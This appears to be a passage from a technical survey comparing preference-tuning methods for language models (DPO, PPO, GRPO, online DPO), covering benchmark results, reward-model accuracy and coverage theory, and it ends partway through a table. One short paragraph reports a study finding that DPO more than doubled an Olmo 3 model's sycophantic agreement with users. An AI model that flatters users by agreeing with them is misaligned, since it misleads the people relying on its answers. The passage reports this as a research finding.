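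The larger reward model was most useful when the prompts matched the test. PPO with a 70B reward model, run on the questions from GSM8K's training set, raised the policy's score on the test questions from 46 to 62 per cent. DPO could not have used those training questions until someone had produced pairs of answers to them. Adding maths and coding prompts to a general mix gave no such benefit. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered the average score with the 70B reward model from 65.8 to 58.9, largely because the reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6.

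### Dialogue and programming contests

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger gaps in its comparison of the methods on two dialogue datasets and two sets of programming problems.

On HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B scored 0.532 after SFT, 0.611 after DPO and 0.718 after PPO, as measured by a reward model not used in training. Across the β values tested, PPO's scores ranged from 0.629 to 0.720 and DPO's from 0.597 to 0.611, so the worst PPO run beat the best DPO run. But when GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, it preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

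In the safety test, DPO's results depended heavily on the starting model. When Xu and colleagues began from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, 55.4 per cent of the DPO model's answers were safe, against 99.5 per cent for PPO. After they fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the preference dataset, DPO's rate rose to 71.8 per cent and PPO's stayed almost the same at 99.6. PPO's answers were also rated more helpful both times. The main results table lists a higher safety rate for DPO, 95.8 per cent, but that figure matches a run in which the researchers had removed every pair whose answers were both safe or both unsafe. Removing the pairs with two safe answers made the model less helpful.

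The most striking result came from the contest problems in CodeContest, where Code Llama 34B solved 15.2 per cent of the test problems after SFT and 22.4 per cent after PPO. After DPO it solved none and wrote meaningless fragments of code. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, the same model solved 38.6 per cent within five tries after SFT, 44.4 per cent after PPO, and 34.2 per cent after an iterative form of DPO trained on the model's own answers. PPO did not help the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, which went from 30.0 to 29.4 per cent.

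These coding results provide little evidence about learned reward models, because PPO didn't use one. A program ran each solution against test cases and gave a reward of 10 if the solution passed them all and 0 otherwise, which is close to what developers now call verifiable-reward training.

Xu and colleagues also tuned the two methods unevenly. For DPO, they fixed the learning rate at twice the value that had worked for Zephyr and searched mainly over batch size. For PPO, they ran a separate study in which they added one change at a time.

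| PPO setup, each row adding to the one above | HH-RLHF score | APPS, introductory (%) | APPS, competition (%) | CodeContest, within 1,000 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| Normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| Moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

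Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages within each batch so that they average zero and have a standard spread, which keeps the size of the updates steady. Larger batches, 512 answers by default, reduce the noise in each update. A moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty doesn't tie the policy to its starting point for the whole run. These three changes made little difference for dialogue but decided the outcome for code. On introductory problems, basic PPO scored less than half as high as the SFT model and far below the iterative form of DPO, so a comparison using only basic PPO would have favoured DPO.

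The advice on batch size may not carry over to other projects. Ivison and colleagues also normalised the advantages, but they generated answers to only 64 prompts at a time. Raising this to 512, while still updating the model on 64 at a time, cut training from 60 hours to 12 and lowered the average score by 0.6 points.

### Tülu 3's trials

Later in 2024 the Tülu 3 team tested the algorithms again, using an early version of its SFT model and only UltraFeedback preference data. The SFT model averaged 55.7 across the benchmarks.

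| Algorithm | Runs | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| Plain DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO with a reward model | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

The team tried length-normalised DPO more times than any other algorithm, and it produced both the best model and the worst. With three passes over the data and a learning rate of 0.0000005, increasing β from 2 to 15 raised the average from 46.8 to 55.7. With β at 5, cutting the number of passes from three to one raised it from 53.4 to 57.3. The team tried plain DPO only once, with three passes, so it is unclear whether a single pass would have helped it as much.

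The best settings can differ between datasets. When the team trained its 70-billion-parameter model with length-normalised DPO on one mix of pairs, a learning rate of 0.0000005 scored 1.6 points higher than 0.0000002. On the mix the team finally chose, the lower rate scored 3.2 points higher.

Later in development, the team compared DPO and PPO on a larger preference mix. It trained a reward model on the same pairs, used the same prompts for PPO, and tried several KL penalties and warm-up schedules. PPO's best average score was slightly below DPO's. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two multi-GPU machines, and the DPO run took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. The team trained the reward model only once, without trying to improve it, and said that more tuning might well raise PPO's score. The comparison therefore shows how PPO performs when a capable team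 has limited time to work on it.

### Tests from 2026

The 2024 results are dated. Ivison and colleagues started from a Tülu 2 model that solved 46 per cent of GSM8K, while Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model solved 84 per cent after DPO. A method that helps a weak model with arithmetic or code may help a strong one less.

A newer comparison with learned reward models favours DPO, at least on material like the training data. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They tested DPO, PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't use PPO's value model. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. An LLM judge compared the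 models' summaries with human-written ones. The last column shows the same models' results on news articles, which were not part of their training.

| Training | Wins on Reddit posts (%) | Wins on news articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |

DPO did far better than the other two methods on Reddit posts, but all three performed about equally on news. Karouzos and colleagues think DPO specialises in whatever distinguishes the answers in its fixed set of pairs. They attribute PPO's result partly to its known instability. PPO finished well below its starting model on the task it was trained for, which suggests a failed training run more than a limit of the method. The result still shows that PPO remained hard to run in 2026.

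DPO can also make a model's answers less varied, which win rates don't measure. In another experiment, the researchers used a stronger model's summaries as the chosen answers. On a scale where higher means more varied in meaning, summaries from DPO and similar offline methods scored 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. About a tenth of the summaries from models trained this way followed one template that began "The article discusses".

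Model size can reverse the ranking of methods. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K's training problems in about 240 runs. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO solved 58.0 per cent of the test problems, SFT 54.4, DPO 49.1 and SimPO 38.7. At 7 billion, SimPO solved 85.8 per cent, DPO 83.9 and SFT 76.4. Li didn't run GRPO at that size. On MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored within 0.54 points of one another.

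Much of the difference on GSM8K comes from formatting. Before any of this training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 per cent when answers in any format counted and 10.7 per cent when only the standard format did. An algorithm can therefore raise the score a lot by teaching a model to format its answers, without making it better at arithmetic.

Li also tested plain DPO against 19 variants of it, with five runs each at 1.5 billion parameters. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about one point. The data don't justify that conclusion, because the best variant, ORPO, averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, and five runs are too few to tell whether that lead is real. Li also ran every variant with its published default settings, and Tülu 3's trials show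 how much settings can affect results.

Smaller tests gave similar results. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tried four alternatives to DPO on two review-writing tasks, found none consistently better, and kept DPO. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports that several variants gave no consistent gain over SimPO and were often more sensitive to their settings, though its own variant beat both SimPO and DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

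### What open recipes do now

DPO remains the usual choice for open models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls it the most widely adopted method of preference tuning and credits its simplicity and efficiency. In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, verifiable-reward training follows DPO, and Ettinger and colleagues use this order for both Olmo 3's ordinary chat model and its reasoning model. Rufus-Air and Mellum2 are exceptions.

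The Tülu 3 team's experiments give a reason to run DPO before verifiable-reward training. Verifiable-reward training reached the same reward on the training problems from an SFT model as from a DPO model, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point to get there, and a stronger starting model usually did better on test problems. The team also added a learned reward model's score to the score from the program that checks answers. This gave noisier results and worked less well on GSM8K than the program's score alone.

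*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO as before, and that the rate stayed high after the last training stage, which used verifiable rewards.

A published recipe can still leave some training settings uncertain. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated the post-training of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, using the institute's own scripts for SFT, DPO and two rounds of verifiable-reward training. The names of the original reinforcement learning experiments included learning rates of 0.0000007 and 0.0000009, but the published commands used 0.0000005. The logs that could have shown which rates were used were not public.

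The older case for PPO is weaker when verifiable-reward training follows DPO. In the Tülu 2 comparison, PPO's most useful leads were in coding and reasoning, where a program can often check the answer and a later stage can train on the result. None of the matched tests added verifiable-reward training after both methods, so it is unknown whether PPO's lead would remain.

### Settings, algorithms and cost

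The table sets the gap between methods beside the range of scores that one method produced when only its settings changed.

| Test | Gap between methods | Range within one method |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3's early trials, benchmark average | 0.3 (best PPO over plain DPO) | 10.5 (length-normalised DPO) |
| APPS, introductory problems, 34B model | 10.2 (PPO over iterative DPO) | 26.4 (PPO) |
| HH-RLHF dialogue, reward model's score | 0.107 (PPO over DPO) | 0.091 (PPO, varying β) |

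The ranges include bad settings that any developer would drop after seeing the scores, so they overstate the uncertainty for a well-tuned model. But they do show that a single run of each method isn't enough to detect a difference as small as the 0.7 points in the Tülu 2 comparison. The dialogue test is the exception, because PPO won at every value of β.

DPO is the better choice for a team that already has preference pairs but few GPUs. By the Tülu 3 team's figures, one PPO run takes as much machine time as 14 DPO runs, and tuning β, the learning rate and the number of passes can easily gain more than the 0.7 points that PPO added. Ivison and colleagues found a similar ratio of training times, with DPO taking about 9 hours and PPO taking three days, plus another 10 hours for its reward model. In their experiments, a better preference dataset also improved results several times as much as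 changing the algorithm did.

PPO or GRPO with a learned reward model makes sense for a team that has already tuned DPO, can train a large reward model, and has many prompts from its target task but no preference pairs for them. It may also suit a product whose answers need to stay varied, or one that will receive inputs unlike its preference data. If a program can check the answers, the team can skip the learned reward model and spend the money on training with verifiable rewards.

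## Why training on fresh answers helps

PPO's small lead in the Tülu 2 comparison could come from training on fresh answers, or from an explicit reward model that judges unfamiliar answers better than DPO's implicit reward does. Developers can test the two explanations separately with a version of DPO that generates new answers during training, because it can use any scorer. If fresh answers explain the lead, a team can train on them without running PPO.

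### Answers missing from the pairs

DPO's loss depends only on the two answers in each pair, so it does not determine the probability of any other answer. Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a prompt that has three possible answers and a dataset with a single pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Answer missing from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
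| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy PPO finds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the chosen answer with probability $a$ and the rejected one with probability $b$, the DPO loss here is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero when $b = 0$ and $a > 0$. A policy that gives the missing answer 90 per cent of the time and the chosen answer the other 10 per cent therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the chosen answer. PPO can't learn to give the missing answer, because its optimal policy only reweights the reference model's answers, and the reference model never gives that one.

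Xu and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any policy PPO can find by optimising a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that minimises that loss. DPO can therefore end up with any bad policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model, or with other bad policies that PPO cannot find.

The example exaggerates PPO's safety, because a language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference model gave the missing answer a probability of 1 per cent. With β = 0.1, PPO would also make it nine times as likely as the chosen answer if the reward model scored it just 0.61 points higher. PPO's protection depends partly on how well the reward model scores answers missing from its training data. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that the reward model and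 DPO both overrated some of these missing answers. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such answers rare because its KL penalty applied to them too.

### Coverage

Researchers use the term coverage for how well a dataset represents the answers that a trained policy might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by the largest value of

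$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over all prompts and answers, assuming that the reference model wrote the pairs. A value of 1,000 means that the policy gives some answer 1,000 times as often as the model that supplied the data. Global coverage puts a limit $C$ on this ratio for every possible policy. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so its $C$ is never larger and can be far smaller.

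Song and colleagues then suppose that each method has learned the reward with an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's answers. The resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the global figure for DPO and the local one for reinforcement learning with a reward model. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the policy that maximises the shared objective has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most 2R/β, so policies that diverge further don't matter. DPO has no such limit, because it restrains the policy only on answers in the data.

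Song and colleagues' proof that DPO needs global coverage also uses three answers, one of which the reference model never gives. In the example from Xu and colleagues, the rater always prefers the chosen answer, which implies an infinite difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model. Song and colleagues avoid this weakness by keeping the rewards finite, and they let DPO estimate them almost perfectly for the two answers in the data. If the policy gives each of these answers slightly too little probability, the remainder must go to the third. The KL divergence is then infinite, so the policy's score on the shared objective is minus infinity. With a real model, the penalty would be large instead of infinite.

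These worst-case results don't show how often DPO fails in practice. Song and colleagues tested their explanation with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). HyPO trains on the usual pairs with the DPO loss, but it also samples new answers from the policy to compute a KL penalty. No reward model or judge scores the new answers, so any improvement must come from the penalty.

| Model and test | DPO | HyPO |
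|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, Reddit summaries, win rate (%) | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL divergence from reference model | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries, win rate (%) | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL divergence from reference model | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, MT-Bench | 7.75 | 8.09 |

Before this training, the Llama model scored 26.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.10 on MT-Bench. DPO lowered the MT-Bench score, a loss that HyPO avoided. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rate on summaries is still below published results for PPO. A penalty on fresh answers seems to explain part of PPO's advantage, and scoring those answers may explain more of it.

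### Explicit and implicit reward models

Scoring fresh answers helps only if the scores are accurate. A DPO-trained policy can act as a reward model because its implicit reward ranks any two answers, but earlier studies found that it usually ranks them less accurately than an explicit reward model does. This is odd, because developers can train both from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. An explicit reward model adds one layer that computes a score from the model's internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit one adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens.

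Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to wording. They took prompts asking whether a model agreed with a statement, wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the implicit models had learned to prefer disagreement when the wording was new.

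The reason is how an update affects other answers. In an explicit reward model, raising the score of a chosen answer also raises the scores of answers with similar internal representations, and these answers tend to have similar meanings. In an implicit reward model, the effect also depends on whether the answers share tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making "yes" more likely can make "sure" less likely in the same position, which lowers the reward for "sure" even though it means the same thing. In a simplified case, with one-token answers and frozen internal representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model never does better than chance on answers made of new tokens.

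They then trained both kinds on real data, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of pairs each kind ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | More of the same | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
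| RewardMATH | More of the same | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Maths answers from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit reward models handled new wording better than implicit ones, but not new subjects. After training on chat data, the implicit models were ten points more accurate on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. In preference tuning, the prompts usually come from the same pool as the pairs, so fresh answers are more likely to differ in wording than in subject, which favours an explicit reward model. Explicit models also separate good answers from bad ones by a wider margin, which gives reinforcement learning a stronger signal.

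### Why scoring new answers helps without new information

If developers train the reward model on the same pairs as DPO, its scores for fresh answers contain no new information about what raters want, because processing a dataset can't add information to it (the data-processing inequality). Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions, training with a reward model produces the same policy as training on the pairs directly. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions.

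They then ran an experiment that came close to these conditions and still found a gap. Starting from Pythia models fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts, they trained one copy with ordinary DPO. For another copy, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both copies had the same loss, settings and number of training steps. Judged by GPT-4o, the copy trained on its own summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher. Training on scored summaries also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the original pairs.

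Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gain. Adding almost twice as many prompts again barely changed the win rate, which suggests that the gain didn't come simply from having more data. They also tested whether the reward model benefited from pairs written by a wide range of models. When they replaced these with pairs from the SFT model alone, labelled by GPT-4o, a round of training on fresh summaries still improved the DPO policy. They accept that coverage contributes, but point out that the gap remained even though both versions had the same kind of restraint.

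Their own explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from a limited number of pairs, and the policy then only has to learn to satisfy that rule. DPO has to choose among all possible policies, including those that would be best only under a very complicated rule. The extra choices would do no harm with unlimited pairs, but with a limited number they make it easier for DPO to settle on the wrong policy.

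If this explanation is right, the gap should close when judging an answer is as hard as writing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, fresh answers raised the win rate by about one point at most. When they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts words shared in order with a human-written summary, fresh answers brought no gain. Judging by ROUGE-L is as hard as writing a good answer because it requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knows that summary can copy it.

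Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account. They trained Pythia 1B on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The implicit reward model distinguished real cycles from false ones with 99.3 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the explicit one, yet the same model couldn't write a single correct cycle. A policy can evidently learn to judge answers without learning to produce them, so the difficulty of producing answers doesn't explain why implicit reward models are less accurate. It could still explain why policies trained with DPO are worse.

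The ROUGE-L result fits both accounts, because a scorer that relies on exact words is at no disadvantage when the metric counts exact words. The two-word result fits the account from Swamy and colleagues better, since exact wording matters at least as much in a very short answer. All of their evidence comes from small models on one task, summarisation.

### When each method wins

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives a more general answer by comparing the methods according to what their models can represent. It assumes unlimited preference pairs and perfect optimisation, and scores each policy on the objective the methods share, using the true reward.

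| | The reward model can represent the true reward | The reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods find it | DPO does at least as well and can do better |
| **The policy can't** | Reward-model training does at least as well and can do better | Either can win |

When the reward model is good but the policy is limited, reward-model training finds the best policy within those limits. DPO may miss it, and the paper includes a case where sampling fresh answers for DPO doesn't help. When only the reward model is limited, its errors carry over into the policy. DPO avoids these errors because it doesn't use a reward model. When both are limited in exactly the same way, reward-model training has no advantage over ordinary DPO, but DPO on fresh answers can beat both because it focuses training on the answers the limited model actually gives.

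Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model agreed with these predictions. Reward-model training did better when the researchers limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and online DPO did better when they limited the reward model by freezing everything except its last block and output layer.

Real projects also have a limited number of pairs, and in theory a reward model can make better use of them. Suppose the true reward depends on only $k$ of an answer's $d$ features. In a task with two-token answers that the paper constructs, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$ with $n$ pairs, while DPO's error can shrink no faster than $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, and ignoring constants, the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's. DPO has a harder target because it must learn, at each token, how good the finished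 answer is likely to be. That depends on the reference model's token probabilities as well as on the reward, so the target can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. The estimator with the fastest rate is hard to compute, and the practical alternative in the paper improves more slowly. In the GPT-2 experiments, with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, explicit reward models outperformed implicit ones as the number of pairs fell. But Swamy and colleagues found that the gap in win rate stayed roughly constant as they trained on smaller fractions of their pairs.

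Developers can measure how often an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained policy rank held-out pairs correctly, although they can't check whether a reward model can represent what people want. Ranking accuracy is a useful guide because *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* links the better policy to the better reward. The held-out pairs should include the policy's own answers, since the reward model will have to score those.

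### Online and semi-online DPO

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed pairs with new ones throughout training. One round has five steps:

1. A copy of the current policy, the generator, writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model, an LLM judge or a checking program scores the answers.
3. The training code turns the scores into a pair. With scores of 3.1, 2.4, 0.9 and −0.5, the usual choice is to mark the first answer as chosen and the last as rejected. If a program only marks answers right or wrong, the code picks one of each at random, and it skips the prompt if all the answers are right or all are wrong.
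4. The policy takes a training step on the pairs with the DPO loss.
5. The training code copies the updated policy into the generator, and the next round begins.

Semi-online DPO copies the trained model's weights to the generator less often than fully online DPO. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use $s$ for the number of training steps between copies. Fully online DPO has $s = 1$, while offline DPO has an infinite $s$ because the generator never changes. A larger $s$ makes training easier to run, since other GPUs can generate many answers in parallel without waiting for each update.

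Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in this way on two tasks. For chat, they took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored answers with Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model. For maths, a program compared each final answer with the known one. They also trained the model with GRPO. In the table, Arena-Hard is another chat test with an LLM judge, and Math500 is 500 problems from MATH.

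| Training | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge (%) | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge (%) | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved only about half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and on AlpacaEval 2 with the GPT-4 judge, which is the clearest evidence that fresh answers help. The offline run also trained on the model's own answers, with the same scorer and loss as the online runs, but the model wrote all its answers before training began. The main difference was therefore how old the answers were.

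The answers don't have to be completely fresh. In maths, copying the policy into the generator only once every 100 steps gave 58.9 per cent, which was not clearly different from fully online training because the standard error was more than a point. On Arena-Hard, copying every 10 steps did clearly worse than fully online training with GPT-4o as the judge, but the two were close with GPT-4 as the judge. GRPO was no better than online DPO at maths, and each did better on some of the chat tests, so reinforcement learning had no general advantage once both methods trained on new answers.

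Unlike the maths results, the chat gains may overstate the improvement people would notice. The model trained for 1,500 steps against one reward model, and two LLM judges then graded it, so any preferences the reward model and judges share would raise the score. The online model's AlpacaEval win rate also differed by more than 20 points between the two judges.

Earlier tests with less frequent updates gave mixed results. In iterative DPO, the policy trains on a whole dataset of its own answers before writing the next one. On the HH-RLHF dialogue data, Xu and colleagues found that this raised the reward score to 0.678, more than halfway from offline DPO's score to PPO's. In their safety test, the share of safe answers rose from 71.8 per cent with offline DPO to 86.7 after one round and 99.9 after four, matching PPO. But the answers became slightly less helpful than offline DPO's, which were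 already less helpful than PPO's. On CodeContest, where offline DPO had solved nothing, the iterative version solved 3.2 per cent of the problems, still far fewer than the SFT model, so fresh answers don't fix a DPO run that is failing for other reasons.

Cutting both answers in each pair to the same length may also avoid some of the loss from stale or borrowed answers, without generating new ones. When Xiao and colleagues did this, the AlpacaEval 2 score for an SFT version of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on UltraFeedback's answers rose from 16.9 to 28.4 per cent. For the Instruct version, trained on its own answers, the score rose only from 65.9 to 70.4 per cent. The two models also differed in earlier training, so the comparison only suggests that the change helps more with other models' answers.

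### When answers from other models help more

A model's own answers can be generated before training as well as during it. For offline training, the Tülu 3 team generated answers once, from its SFT model and a range of other models, and had GPT-4o rate them. Including the SFT model's answers gave a higher benchmark average than using other models' answers alone. The team kept the other models' answers in the final mix, so the result supports adding on-policy answers more than using them alone.

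Whether a model's own answers make better training data than other models' answers depends on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave three models two rounds of DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. In each round they used either UltraFeedback's answers, which came from other models, or the model's own. One scorer, PairRM, labelled all the pairs, so differences in labelling can't explain the results. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

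| Answers used in training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B, SFT only | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models', one round | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Its own, one round | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models', two rounds | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models', then its own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from other models' in the first round, and two rounds on its own answers gave its best score, 44.5. For Zephyr, the order of the two kinds of data mattered a great deal. It gained more than twice as much from other models' answers in the first round. After a first round on other models' answers, its own answers added 12.5 points, while more answers from other models added 3. When Zephyr started with its own answers, it still gained more from other models' answers in the second round. Phi-2 did better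 with other models' answers throughout, but its scores moved by only a point or two, which could be noise at such low win rates.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model passes through two stages. At first it needs varied answers to learn what raters prefer, because its own are too limited. Later it needs good answers close to what it would already write. The models' starting points fit this account, because Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been through Meta's full post-training, while this version of Zephyr had only been through SFT. But with three models, other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

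Answers from elsewhere are also necessary when a model can't yet do the task. If a program marks every attempt wrong, there is no correct answer to pair with a wrong one. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the maths prompts in each batch because the attempts were all right or all wrong. Xu and colleagues used correct solutions from the dataset as the chosen answers for programming problems that their model never solved.

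A team whose model has just finished SFT should therefore start with a fixed set of answers from other models, which also takes less compute because the policy doesn't have to generate any. After that, training on pairs made from the model's own answers is likely to help more than a second pass over the old pairs. Semi-online training is worth the extra engineering when the team has a scorer it trusts to judge the model's own answers.

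## How much preference tuning adds to a chat model

In the open models with published scores for each stage, preference tuning has added roughly 2 to 10 points to the benchmark average. PPO's 0.7-point lead over DPO matters more when the total gain is near the bottom of that range. The size of the gain depends far more on the starting model and the preference pairs than on the algorithm.

### Measuring one stage

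Researchers measure what preference tuning adds by running the same tests, with the same prompts and settings, on checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from just before and just after it. Most of the evidence comes from the Tülu and Olmo models, because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases both checkpoints for them.

One run of each test isn't enough, because a chat model usually samples its answers at random and its score changes from run to run. Ettinger and colleagues tested 14 models three times each and averaged the standard deviations. The average was 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 1.2 on AlpacaEval, 0.9 on IFEval, and 0.3 on both MATH and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. With one run per checkpoint, a difference has to exceed about 4 points on GPQA, or 0.7 on MATH, to be unlikely to be due to chance. Averaging three runs, as Ettinger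 and colleagues did for their 7-billion-parameter models, lowers these thresholds to about 2.4 and 0.4 points.

Even when scores are averaged, two sources can report different sizes for a small gain. The *Olmo 3* report gives the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model a safety score of 89.5 before DPO and 89.9 after it, a gain of 0.4 points. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Instruct DPO* gives 89.2 and 90.2, a gain of 1.0 points.

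Repeated tests of one trained model don't show how much the score would change if the developers trained it again. Developers also tend to keep their best run. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and chose among the results partly by benchmark score, so the published gains are probably higher than a typical run would give.

In one experiment, most of the gain from DPO remained after a later training stage that could have supplied the same gain. Ettinger and colleagues ran verifiable-reward training from both the SFT and DPO checkpoints of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Before this stage, the SFT model averaged 70.1 on a set of ten tests and the DPO model averaged 72.7, a lead of 2.6 points. Afterwards, the averages were 71.9 and 74.1, a lead of 2.2 points.

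After verifiable-reward training, DPO's remaining lead varied by test. On AIME 2025, a set of difficult contest mathematics problems, the model that skipped DPO scored almost as high as the model that had it, and on IFEval it scored slightly higher. It was still 7.5 points behind on GPQA, although that comparison rests on a single run, and it also remained behind on AlpacaEval.

### Scores by stage in three generations

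The table gives average scores after each stage. The tests differ by model family, so the averages are comparable only within a row. The four Olmo 3 models are an exception because they share the same 17 tests. The Tülu 2 rows use UltraFeedback, the best dataset for that model.

| Model | After SFT | After preference tuning | After verifiable-reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B, DPO | 56.8 | 61.0 | Not used |
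| Tülu 2 13B, PPO | 56.8 | 62.2 | Not used |
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 41.3 | 48.7 | 52.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 50.3 | 60.6 | 66.2 |

SFT usually does more than preference tuning to turn a pretrained model into a useful one. On the truthfulness test that Ivison and colleagues used, the pretrained Llama 2 13B scored 32.7, the SFT version 56.6 and the DPO version 69.3. In coding, SFT raised the score from 30.7 to 45.1, and DPO added less than a point.

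DPO produced nearly all of the improvement after SFT in the two smaller Tülu 3 models. The next table gives Lambert and colleagues' scores after SFT, DPO and verifiable-reward training, in that order.

| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Tülu 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
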